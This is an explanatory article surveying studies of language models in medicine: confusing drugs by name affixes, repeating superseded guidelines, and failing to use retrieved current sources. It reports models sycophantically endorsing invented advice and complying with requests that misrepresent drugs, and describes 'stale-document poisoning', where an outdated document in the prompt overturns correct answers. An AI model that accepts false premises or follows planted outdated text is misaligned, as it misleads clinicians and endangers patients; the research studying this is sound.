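The researchers averaged each score over ten made-up variants of the name and called a drug affix-dependent if its affix score was at least 0.1 higher than the others. In the multiple-choice task, 206 of the 653 real drugs were affix-dependent for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. Another 250 drugs for Qwen and 384 for OLMo produced no reliable signal, meaning the model didn't consistently distinguish the real name from nonsense. Fewer drugs were affix-dependent in the open task (110 for Qwen and 80 for OLMo), where the model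 had to judge whether a drug suited a condition and the drug's class alone helped less.

The models seldom said they were relying on the affix. When asked to explain its answers about 70 affix-dependent drugs, Qwen chose the right definition 51 times and mentioned the affix in 3 of those explanations. With made-up stems, where the affix was the only clue, it chose the definition that matched the affix 41 times and mentioned the affix 8 times. Readers also could not rely on hedged wording to spot errors, since Gemini 3 Flash expressed uncertainty in only 1.8% of the open answers in which it treated a fake drug as real.

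### How one real drug turns into another

An affix identifies a group of drugs, and a model that relies on it can give details of the wrong drug in that group. When asked whether antazoline works for allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo said it narrows blood vessels, which is how naphazoline works. OLMo then recommended antihistamines instead, although antazoline is an antihistamine. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27. A score above 1 means that made-up names with the same ending raised the model's probability more than the real name did.

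In the same way, OLMo credited seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug, with the targets and breast cancer trials of other -ciclib drugs. These are hand-picked cases from one small model, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't show how common it is.

The same mixing occurs when the drug is fake. Of the 70 sampled answers described earlier, about 79% included facts traceable to a real drug. 31% consisted entirely of such facts, and 47% mixed them with fabrications. The real facts make the errors harder to notice, because a doctor who looks up a single statement may find that it is true of another medicine.

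In a test of advice for people with HIV, ChatGPT may have given the instructions for the wrong drug. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that ChatGPT said ainovirine could be taken with or without food, when the official instruction is to take it on an empty stomach. Doravirine, another HIV drug with the ending -virine, can be taken either way. Confusing the two drugs would produce this error, but the study did not investigate the cause.

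Brand names also cause confusion, because the same medicine can have several unrelated names. *What's in a Name?* cites Gallifant and colleagues (2024), who found models surprisingly fragile when brand and generic drug names were swapped in medical benchmarks.

A model can also match a drug's brand and generic names correctly and still write as though they were different drugs. *When Helpfulness Backfires* tested this with 50 common drugs whose names the models could match almost perfectly. The researchers made requests that treated the two names as different medicines. A similar request would be to tell patients to stop taking Tylenol and switch to acetaminophen, which is the same drug. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied in all 50 cases, and Llama3-8B in 47.

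When the prompt allowed the model to refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. The models already had the necessary knowledge, so a quiz on brand names would not have revealed the problem. These models are now old, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

### Where the affix takes effect inside a model

The researchers also looked for where in the computation the affix matters. OLMo represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, which each of its 32 layers revises. The researchers used a method called activation patching. They ran the model once on a nonsense name and once on the matching fake drug with the real affix. They then copied the activations for one token at one layer from the fake drug's run into the nonsense run, and measured how much more likely the affix's definition became. They repeated this for each layer and position in the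 prompt.

Copying activations had a strong effect at the last token of the drug name in the early-to-middle layers, roughly 2 to 10. In later layers, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. The researchers conclude that the model first combines the affix with the rest of the name and later passes the result to the answer. Real stems with made-up affixes had much weaker effects. For affix-dependent drugs, activations from a fake name worked almost as well as those from the real drug.

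A second experiment supports the claim that these layers cause the behaviour. The researchers found a direction in OLMo's activations, meaning a fixed pattern of increases and decreases, that controls how much the model relies on the affix. They then tested it on fake drugs they had not used to find it. Shifting the activations at layer 8 one way along this direction made the model switch to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the names where it had strongly preferred the affix definition. Shifting them the other way made it accept 76% of the names it had strongly rejected. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect.

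Patching gave similar results in Qwen, but both models are small, and nobody outside a provider can run such experiments on a closed model. For now, the finding is more useful to developers who want to correct the behaviour than to hospitals that rent a model.

### Drugs that arrive after the knowledge cutoff

A medicine approved after a model's knowledge cutoff may appear rarely or never in the training data. If the medicine's name ends in -cillin, the model has little information about it beyond that ending, which is also all it has for the invented drug dimicillin. The model may therefore fail to distinguish the new drug from the invented one. If the model's weights stay frozen for several years, the number of real drugs that are rare or missing in its training data grows, and the risk of confusion may grow too.

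*What's in a Name?* offers some support for this reasoning. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could count how often each real drug appeared in it. In the multiple-choice task, rarer drugs tended to have higher affix scores, although the correlation was weak (−0.21). In the open task, which is closer to ordinary use, frequency and affix score were not significantly correlated. Versions of OLMo saved during training show that it learned to recognize drug classes from affixes before it acquired robust knowledge of individual drugs.

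*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a collection of 62,411 invented terms and names from many fields, provides further support. Only about 300 of these, such as Airsicol and Clutterine, come from a source that includes drug names. Jung and Gonen checked that the invented terms did not appear in a body of text with over 2.6 trillion tokens. They then tested how often models declined to answer questions about these terms and about real terms that occur at most 15 times in the same text. Across eight models and several kinds of question, the rates for invented and rare terms had a correlation of 0.78, compared with only 0.31 for invented and common terms.

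Neither paper tested newly approved drugs, so the link to deployment remains an inference. A direct test would pair each medicine approved after a model's training cutoff with an invented name that has the same affix, and check whether the model can tell which is real. The test would have to account for drugs usually receiving their generic names while still in trials. A newly approved medicine may therefore appear in years of the model's training data, though with little about how doctors use it.

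Affixes also help, because they are designed to reveal a drug's class. A model with no information about a new -ciclib will probably still identify what kind of drug it is. The danger is in details the affix does not supply, such as doses, interactions and trial results. Making a model stricter about unfamiliar names may also lead it to give a doctor the wrong answer that a real new medicine does not exist. Jung and Gonen saw signs of this trade-off, since the models that most often declined to answer about invented terms also tended to decline more often about common real ones.

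### When the user supplies the false name

A false name may come from a mistyped prescription, a patient's faulty memory or a website. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* lists similar sounds and typing errors among the sources of misspelled drug names in health records. A model may correct the spelling, but it may also pick the wrong drug with a similar name. Jung and Gonen describe models that silently replaced an invented term with a similar real one and answered about the real one. A user could easily overlook the substitution.

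*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested false names on a larger scale. It recombined words from a list of 250,000 medicines into 2,000 names that were not on the list, and did the same for animals, plants and bacteria, for a total of 8,000. It then asked 13 models, most of them from 2024, to describe each one. Across all four categories, GPT-4o described 66% of the names as if they were real, Mistral-7B 95%, and Llama-3.1-405B only 11%. The Gemma models refused to describe the false medicines, but they also refused to describe real ones, so their refusals don't show that they could tell false names from real ones.

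Medical training had mixed effects here too. MedGemma answered as if Jung and Gonen's invented biomedical terms were real 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general Gemma model of the same size. BioMistral did so 76% of the time, compared with 67% for the general model it was built on. The training data and method seem to matter more than whether a model is labeled as medical.

The wording of the question also had a large effect. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly treated an invented term as real in 6% of cases when Jung and Gonen asked whether the term existed, and in 42% when they asked what it meant. The second question takes the term's existence for granted, as questions in a clinic usually do. A doctor who has read a drug name on a referral letter is more likely to ask for the dose than whether the drug exists.

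A false detail can be even harder to notice in a clinical case. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short cases, each with one fabricated detail, and gave them to six models. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it elaborated on the false detail. *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*, a news report on the study, gives similar examples, including a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". The details in the study were not drug names.

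Depending on the model and prompt, this happened in 50% to 82% of cases. A warning in the prompt lowered the average from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Omar and colleagues report that making the models' choice of words less random did not significantly help. This suggests that the false answers were often the most likely continuation rather than a result of chance.

Newer models have not clearly solved this. According to the software vendor Respan, a 2026 follow-up with the same procedure found a rate of 65% for GPT-5, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, however, GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of made-up species names when the prompt explicitly offered "NA" as the answer for an unknown species. The comparison is loose because that test covered bacteria rather than clinical cases, but the result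 fits those for Gemini. A good score on a test that asks about unknown names directly may not reliably predict how a model handles such a name halfway through a patient's history.

Models can mistake a name for a drug even when it doesn't resemble one. In *Drug or Pokémon?*, Henry, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could identify fabricated medications. According to the summary in *What's in a Name?*, models mistook the names of Pokémon, the cartoon creatures, for real drugs when they appeared in medication lists. Few Pokémon names have pharmaceutical endings, so in such cases the models probably infer that a name is a drug because it is on the list.

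Models can also pick up false names from the material they learn from or search. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* interviews Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who invented a disease and planted it online, and chatbots later repeated it. The same could happen with an invented drug. The model would then be repeating a source, and a search for the name would appear to confirm that the drug exists.

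### Misheard names

With an AI scribe, the error can occur before the language model writes anything. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and the language model then drafts a note from it. A doctor can notice an odd result such as *plantenzorg* (plant care) for pantoprazole, as in the Dutch case described earlier. But the note may look normal if the recognizer confuses two drugs that sound alike, such as hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

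The language model might correct such a mistake if the conversation makes the drug's purpose clear, for instance because the patient mentioned itching. It might also change the rest of the note to fit the wrong drug, which would remove the clue to the error. Checking the name against a drug register won't catch this, because both drugs exist. Someone has to compare the note with the recording or with what the patient takes, which is how auditors and patients have found errors in scribes' notes.

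## Why does a model repeat guidance that has been superseded?

A model repeats superseded guidance mainly because the old recommendation appears more often in its training text than the new one, and nothing in training marks the old one as outdated. This error can be harder to spot than a fabricated drug name, because the advice was once correct and a doctor who looks it up may find it in a reputable journal.

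### How old recommendations survive in the training text

In 2025, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association changed their advice on mildly raised blood pressure (130–139 over 80–89 mmHg). They lowered the threshold for starting drug treatment from a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease to 7.5%, and introduced a new risk calculator. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a 57-year-old man with a risk of 8.4%. The old guideline recommended only lifestyle changes for him, but he should now get medication as well.

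When a threshold like this changes, the old figure already appears in years of research papers, textbooks, exam questions and patient leaflets, most of which stay online unchanged. The new figure first appears in one guideline and a few commentaries, which often also mention the old one to explain the change.

A simplified calculation shows what this does to a model. Suppose that N_old passages in the training text complete a sentence with the old threshold and N_new passages complete it with the new one. If nothing else distinguishes the passages, the model minimizes its prediction error by matching their shares:

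P(new) = N_new / (N_old + N_new)

Suppose authors write about the subject at a steady rate, the old rule stood for T years, and the new one appeared t years before the knowledge cutoff. The share is then t / (T + t). If the old rule stood for eight years, the new one gets a probability of 11% after one year, 33% after four and 50% after eight. Real models do much better, because they also learn from dates and sources, and developers select their training text and train them further on good answers. But the calculation shows why a model can give the old answer even though its training text includes the new guideline.

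Training also has no step that withdraws a statement. A guideline body can replace a page on its website, but copies of the old page and papers that cite it keep their original wording. Papers that recommend a drug also stay unchanged after regulators withdraw it. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that models may therefore treat old and current recommendations as equally valid. They cite strict blood sugar control in critically ill patients, which early evidence favoured until the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it increased deaths.

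A study of cancer staging offers some support for this account. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026), Huang, Quan and colleagues tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on 1,992 cases. The model was right in 54.5% of cases whose staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and 62.6% of cases whose rules had changed less often. Frequent revision leaves more competing versions in the literature, which could explain the gap, but these cancers may also be harder to stage.

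### A test on real guideline changes

The most direct evidence comes from TempoMed-Bench, a set of questions that Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected 23,195 candidate papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A language model then identified professional societies' guidelines and linked each to the same society's earlier editions on the same topic, producing 3,411 chains of guideline versions.

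The researchers needed the full text of every edition, so they could not use many of the chains. In the rest, a language model looked for recommendations that had changed substantially, and a second model checked that the old and new versions concerned the same patients and the same decision. This left 721 changes, and the researchers turned each into a multiple-choice question. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know".

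One of the changes concerns how doctors in Korea diagnose obesity in adults. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity based the diagnosis on body mass index (BMI) alone, with a threshold of 25. Its 2024 guideline also requires evidence of excess body fat, such as a waist measurement. Doctors should then look for "clinical obesity", which means excess fat together with organ dysfunction, metabolic abnormalities or functional impairment, whatever the BMI.

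The question describes a 45-year-old woman with a BMI of 24.2, a waist of 87 cm, high blood pressure, a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. She is not obese under the 2022 guideline, because her BMI is below 25, but she has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline. A model trained mainly on texts based on the 2022 guideline would probably classify her by BMI alone.

The researchers put each question to the models in three versions, with the options rearranged or relabelled. These are the results for five of the models:

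| Model | Current answer | Outdated answer | Either wrong answer | "I don't know" | Invalid reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| MedGemma-4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated answer about five times as often as the two wrong answers combined, so most of its errors were advice that had once been official. For the much smaller Llama model, the ratio was less than two to one, so a larger share of its errors were unrelated to earlier guidance.

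Some of these questions may have been too easy. In a sample question about safety checklists for radiotherapy, one wrong option proposes removing human verification. The current recommendation is the longest option and addresses most of the needs listed in the question, so a model could pick it without knowing the guideline. The questions also name the guideline and its year, which doctors rarely do when they ask for advice. For both reasons, 70.7% may overstate how often GPT-5 would give current guidance in practice.

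### Why there is no sharp drop at the knowledge cutoff

Guan and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually, and roughly linearly, as the guidelines became more recent. If a model had learned all guidance from before its knowledge cutoff and none from after it, accuracy would drop sharply at that date. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text, while older ones have been widely cited.

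A model's accuracy doesn't necessarily drop sharply after its training cutoff. The trials behind a new recommendation are usually published before the guideline, so the model may have learned the new practice from them. But a hospital can't assume a model knows a guideline just because it came out before the cutoff.

The researchers also changed the year in each question to that of the earlier guideline, which made the outdated option correct. The models' accuracy on these historical questions was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current ones. In one comparison, GPT-5 answered 79.7% of the current questions correctly and 37.7% of the historical ones. (Its score on current questions is higher there than in the main results. Search tools, which the researchers also tried, had mixed effects.)

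This may still be consistent with the idea that old guidance dominates the training text, because the "current" guidelines in the test date from 2008 to 2026 and authors had been repeating many of them for years. A model may learn one answer to each clinical question, usually the one that appears most often in the training text, and give it largely regardless of the year. It would then do well on established current guidance and badly on both historical guidance and very recent changes. This would explain both results, but nobody has tested it directly. If the current option is often easy to guess from its wording, that would also lower the historical scores.

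### A test with invented old guidance

Wu and colleagues built a benchmark that they first called DriftMedQA. They collected 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and wrote a contradictory "pseudo-outdated" version of each by hand. For example, they might raise an age limit from 60 to 70, change a blood sugar threshold or replace one drug with another.

The 195 recommendations each had two versions, and a language model turned every version into eleven patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Ten of the eleven included a social or cognitive influence, such as a patient's self-diagnosis. Seven models, including GPT-4o, had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

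GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 28%. GPT-4o had the best average of the two rates, at 65%, while a model that endorsed everything would score 50%. Ministral-8B rejected 80% of the altered recommendations, but judging by its average, it endorsed at most about 40% of the current ones. It was more likely to reject recommendations of either kind, so its high rejection rate doesn't show that it knew which advice was current.

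The benchmark also measures how often a model contradicts itself. Among the pairs where a model endorsed at least one version, the researchers calculated the share where it endorsed both. Ministral-8B had the lowest share, at 34%. The average across models was above 50% for changes of treatment and for changes in how doctors deliver or monitor care.

The main objection is that the researchers invented the old versions, so a model that endorses one is probably not repeating old guidance from its training text. It is probably accepting plausible but wrong advice from the prompt, which is closer to sycophancy. Guan and colleagues note the same difference between this benchmark and their own. The published version of the paper also emphasizes time less. Wu and colleagues now call the benchmark ConflictMedQA, and the abstract describes the rejected recommendations as "incorrect", where the earlier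 version said "outdated".

Some of the contradictions are also mild. In 53 of the 195 pairs, only the strength of the recommendation differs, for example "may consider" versus "should recommend", and a doctor could reasonably accept both. The benchmark also doesn't show whether real outdated advice is harder for a model to reject, because real publications support it, or easier, because later papers explain why doctors abandoned it.

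### Models newer than GPT-5

TempoMed-Bench has no results for models newer than GPT-5, but other tests suggest that the problem continues. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the December 2025 and September 2026 contents of *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians. They created 630 patient scenarios from substantive changes in 140 topics. When given no sources, seven Gemini models followed the updated recommendation 70.9% of the time on average and often gave the superseded one. The larger and newer models, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, did better.

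The same models averaged about 77% on a general set of 3,200 scenarios. The comparison is rough because the grading instructions differed, and some changes to guidance may be too recent for the models to have seen. The grader was a Gemini model, and the researchers had not checked its grades against doctors' for these scenarios.

Huang and colleagues tested models on lung cancer questions from MedGUIDE, whose answer key follows American guidelines from 2024. Only 43.8% of the key's answers still agreed with the latest guideline, so a model that always followed current guidance should match the key about 44% of the time. GPT-5.4 matched it 82.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%. Even if each model was right on every question whose answer had not changed, it must have given the outdated answer to at least 38% of all the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the key 50.6% of the time, which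 implies outdated answers to at least 6.8%.

These rates are substantial for recent models, but the current recommendation may not have been among the options for every question. The models may also have seen the published questions and their old answers during training.

A model that hasn't learned the current rule may also give a rule from another country or one for a different group of patients. This happened on a few of Epstein's 20 questions about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health. Other wrong answers to those questions gave an older rule. Declining to answer would have warned the user, but most models rarely did so. Across the whole test, GPT-6 Astra, one of the two best models, declined 0.7% of the questions and answered 7.3% wrongly.

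### Do models revert to old guidance?

Strictly speaking, a model has reverted only if it used to give the new recommendation and has gone back to the old one, so a model that never learned the new recommendation doesn't count. To show reversion, researchers would have to ask a model the same question several times before and after an update or a fine-tuning run (additional training on a smaller, chosen set of texts), and find that its answers changed from the new recommendation to the old one more often than chance would explain. Nobody appears to have published such a result for medical guidance.

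A model that has learned a new guideline could plausibly go back to repeating the old one. Training on the new guideline makes the new answer more probable but does not delete the old one, so later training on something else could make the old answer more likely again. The closest evidence on updates is the thyroid study described earlier, in which some chatbot answers moved away from the guidelines. Those changes could be due to chance, and an answer can move away from a guideline without returning to an older one.

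For fine-tuning, the closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B on the 2026 American cancer guidelines using four question formats. They labelled about 50 of their staging cases (2.5%) "reversion" cases, in which applying an earlier staging rule would change the patient's stage. The original model got 56% of these right, and the fine-tuned versions got between 54% and 62%. The only decline, with fill-in-the-blank questions, was one case.

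The outdated lung cancer questions also test for reversion, because a model that reverted would agree more with the old answers. Qwen3-4B's agreement fell after training in every format, from 32.7% to between 23.2% and 28.7%. Llama-3.1-8B appears to be an exception, since its agreement rose from 36.4% to 42.4% after training on fill-in-the-blank questions.

However, the 42.4% figure is doubtful. In the other eight rows of results for this test, the Llama score is exactly 3.7 points above the Qwen score. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such a constant gap. With the same gap, the Llama score after fill-in-the-blank training would be 32.4%, a fall instead of a rise. The 42.4% may be a misprint, and the Llama results as a whole need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

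There is better evidence that changing the prompt can bring back old advice. When Bergamaschi and colleagues put the superseded edition in the prompt, every model followed the current guidance much less often than it did without a source. The old text must have made the models get some recommendations wrong that they got right without it. An outdated document in a hospital's retrieval index could have the same effect.

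How a question is presented can also matter. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B until it preferred the current version in all 195 of their pairs. When they then tested it on the patient scenarios, it still endorsed both versions in 43% of the pairs where it endorsed at least one, compared with 45% before training. The model could identify the current recommendation from the text alone, but often also accepted the contradictory one when it was part of a patient's story. The old versions were invented, so this is evidence of unstable answers more than of a return to real past guidance.

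Changing the year in a prompt can change a model's answer. For each year from 2000 to 2026, Guan and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a current statement and an outdated one, according to the latest guideline as of that year. A model that handled the dates correctly would switch from the old statement to the new one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases. In 78%, its answers fitted none of the regular patterns the researchers had defined, such as always preferring the new statement.

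Some of GPT-5's irregularity is probably due to chance, because it was the only model that the researchers ran without minimizing randomness, and a single stray answer among the 54 for each case may be enough to break a pattern. But GPT-4.1 was still irregular in 64% of cases, even with randomness minimized.

Instructions have a smaller effect. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B both the old recommendation and the text of the new guideline, and 5.9% of its answers kept outdated content. When they told it to prioritize the revised evidence, the share fell to 4.3%. A hospital that deleted such an instruction to shorten its system prompt would probably lose that improvement.

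## Does giving the model current sources solve the problem?

Giving a model the current guideline corrects most of its outdated answers, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a deployed system has to find the right text and then follow it. The system searches an index of passages taken from documents and gives the model those whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. The answer can still be outdated if the index contains an old edition, if the search returns old and new editions together or misses the current passage, or if the model answers from what it learned in training despite the passage.

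### How much the right text helps

The World Health Organization published new hepatitis B guidelines on 29 March 2024. Within a week, Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues asked GPT-4 about five invented patients for whom the 2015 and 2024 editions gave different advice (*The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, 2025). One was a 36-year-old man with a raised liver enzyme and 3,000 units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The 2024 edition lowered the threshold for treating him from 20,000 units to 2,000.

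Seven doctors judged whether the answers agreed with the new guidelines. Agreement rose from 18 of 35 judgements (51%) to 32 (91%) when the researchers attached the new text. The study used only five cases, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The researchers attached the whole guideline themselves, so the study did not test whether software would have found it.

Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), in *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, asked several models 130 questions based on 13 American neurology guidelines, four times each. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly on its own and 87% with an index of the guidelines. A different model with web search answered 67% correctly. The index had an advantage because it contained only the guidelines that the questions came from.

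Newer models also benefit from current sources. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that seven Gemini models followed newly updated recommendations 15 percentage points more often when the prompt included the updated edition. The average rose to about 86%, so about one answer in seven still did not follow the recommendations in the prompt.

### An old edition in the index

An index is a copy of its sources as they were on a particular day. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), for example, describes a system that searches the guidelines NICE issues for England, using a copy from 16 July 2025. If nobody updated the copy, the system would keep giving the July 2025 advice, with a genuine citation that makes the answer look reliable.

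An old document can also mislead a model that knows the current answer. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance, 87 of them in medicine. They first asked each model about the current guidance without giving it a document. When the model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated recommendation in the prompt, and they counted how often the answer became wrong.

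On the medical questions, this happened to 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Developers have good reason to include this instruction because it should help a model follow new guidelines, but it also makes the model more likely to follow outdated ones.

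A stronger model's greater knowledge did not protect it from outdated documents. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 of the medical questions correctly, but it got 74 of those wrong when given an outdated document, probably with an instruction to follow it. When given current documents, six open models each answered at least 86 of the 87 questions correctly.

Each document in these tests was a single sentence with a year. A real guideline has more clues to its age, and its web page may carry a notice of a new edition, so these rates may be higher than those of real systems. But software that cuts guidelines into passages can remove those clues.

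Adding dates to the passages helps less than one might expect. Ahmed and colleagues asked models about each of 50 old recommendations twice, changing only the stated date of the question, from one when the recommendation still applied to one when it no longer did. Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. If the prompt also stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters improved much less.

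A hospital's index should therefore record when each recommendation was published and when it stopped applying. The end date isn't known until a new recommendation replaces the old one, and someone then has to add the date to the old entry or delete the entry.

### Old and new editions together

If a hospital adds the new edition of a guideline without removing the old one, a search is likely to return both, because they cover the same subject in similar words and so have similar embeddings. Masanneck and colleagues list merging old and new sources as a typical error of retrieval systems. In one of their examples, a model combined contradictory guidelines on how to investigate a patent foramen ovale, a small opening between the upper chambers of the heart.

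In *HealthContradict* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting health information, every model was less accurate when given one correct and one incorrect document than when given none. One biomedical model scored 5.9 percentage points higher when the correct document came last.

One remedy is to rank newer documents higher before the model receives them. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. When the dates were accurate, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It helped little when dates were missing, and it could favour the outdated documents when dates were wrong. Ranking by date also can't help when a recent article repeats an old rule.

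### When the search misses the passage

Search tools made little difference on TempoMed-Bench, the test of real guideline changes described earlier. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two systems that can search the medical literature, ToolUniverse and Biomni. Accuracy changed by between −3.15 and +14.14 points, but the largest gain was on questions about what an old guideline recommended. On current guidance, the best result came from GPT-5 with ToolUniverse, where accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With Biomni, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 76.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by about one point in either direction, which could be chance.

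Guan and colleagues attribute the disappointing results mainly to conflicts among the retrieved documents. In their example, the model was asked about follow-up after drug treatment for a rare tumour of the digestive tract. It found the right Spanish guideline along with several other documents, then answered wrongly.

The model's search records suggest another explanation. The tools returned the guideline's abstract and short web snippets, none of which described the follow-up schedule, apart from one garbled fragment. The model had found the right document but apparently not the passage that answered the question. If this is common, search tools that read full guidelines would do better than those in the test.

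Finding the right document is also harder when the diagnosis is unknown. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five titles from a catalogue of 354 topics. Its choices included the right topic for 97% of questions about treatment, where the disease is usually clear, but for only 56% of questions about the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. Masanneck and colleagues found a smaller gap. GPT-4o with the guideline index answered 92% of direct questions correctly and 82% of questions about a patient, probably because a patient's story shares fewer words with the guideline.

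In the Gemini test, choosing more than three documents found the right topic more often, but the extra documents distracted the model, which largely cancelled the benefit. Even the right document can contain too much irrelevant material. All seven models did better with the relevant section alone than with the full text, which also covers other patient groups and later lines of treatment.

Web search raised the Gemini models' agreement with updated guidance by 4.6 points on average, less than a third of the gain from giving them the updated edition of *BMJ Best Practice*. The comparison somewhat favors the second method, because the answer key came from that edition and other current guidelines may recommend something slightly different. Still, Bergamaschi and colleagues note that a single round of searching can miss recent revisions or return older sources.

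### When the model has the passage and ignores it

A model can also retrieve the right passage and still answer from its weights. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) tested this by replacing the evidence that a medical search agent had retrieved with irrelevant text. A version of the agent trained with rewards only for correct final answers fell just from 74.6% to 69.4% accuracy, so it had hardly been using the evidence. Another version, also rewarded for basing its answers on the evidence, lost 16.6 points.

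The version that hardly used the evidence it retrieved would score well on an ordinary test, because what it learned in training is usually right. But after a guideline changed, it might retrieve and cite the new text and still give the old advice.

Larger models can also fail to rely on a supplied text. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on tasks that required it to use such a text when the text implausibly contradicted what the model had learned in training. The test was not specifically medical.

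These results seem to conflict with those of Ahmed and colleagues, who found that models followed outdated documents too readily. Plausibility may explain part of the difference. *Task Matters* found that models were more likely to rely on what they learned in training when the text they were given was less plausible, and an old medical recommendation is plausible because it was once standard. By the same logic, a model might not follow a new recommendation that reverses decades of practice. But the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested almost always followed the current recommendation when it was the only document, so this problem may be uncommon for short, clear statements.

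### Checking for withdrawn drugs

A system can check the model's answer afterwards instead of relying on the model to use its sources properly. Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust but Verify* with 103 multiple-choice questions. In each question, the formerly correct answer is a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, banned or given a boxed warning, the strongest safety warning on US drug labels. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of its heart risks.

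Five open models answered the questions alone and then with an auditing step. In this step, the same model extracted the name of the drug it had recommended, searched the web for the drug's regulatory status and judged whether it was safe. If it judged the drug unsafe, the system tried again, up to three times, and could end by refusing to recommend anything.

| Model | Chose the withdrawn or restricted drug: alone | With audit | Error rate: alone | With audit |
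|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 34% | 99% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92% | 31% | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77% | 31% | 94% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 28% | 90% | 36% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84% | 26% | 99% | 36% |

The design of the test inflates the error rates of 90% to 99%. The models had to explain why the correct option was correct and finish with its letter. The prompt gave them no option to decline, and the answer key listed the withdrawn or restricted drug as correct. Even a model with information about rofecoxib's history might have picked it as the expected answer.

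Only a refusal counted as safe, so the error rate also includes answers that named one of the other drugs. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers on 18 questions, and some of those drugs may have been reasonable choices.

Unlike the model alone, the audited system could search the web and had permission to refuse. Osama and colleagues did not test permission to refuse by itself, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the search. Permission alone can matter a lot, as it did for GPT-4o in the test of brand and generic names described earlier.

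The remaining errors are also hard to interpret. Doctors still prescribe many drugs that have boxed warnings, and the auditor was told to look for banned or withdrawn drugs. If it approved a drug that only carries a warning, it followed its instructions, but the test counted an error. Other errors may have come from technical faults, because between 14% and 26% of the calls to the system's components failed.

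The evidence on leading commercial models consists of a few examples, too few to show how often they give outdated answers despite having access to current sources. In one, GPT-5.3, with web search on, acknowledged that rofecoxib had been withdrawn but still selected it. This may be another case of a model overriding its sources, or the model may have answered the exam question as written.

The study does support the narrower conclusion that small and medium-sized open models usually pick the familiar drug when they must pick an option, and that an outside check combined with the option to refuse prevents more than half of these choices.

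### Checking an answer claim by claim

A more detailed check compares every statement in an answer with the guideline. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested this with 160 questions on four European heart guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 first wrote an answer of six or seven sentences without sources. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared each one with five passages from the guidelines. If a passage contradicted a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, for up to three rounds.

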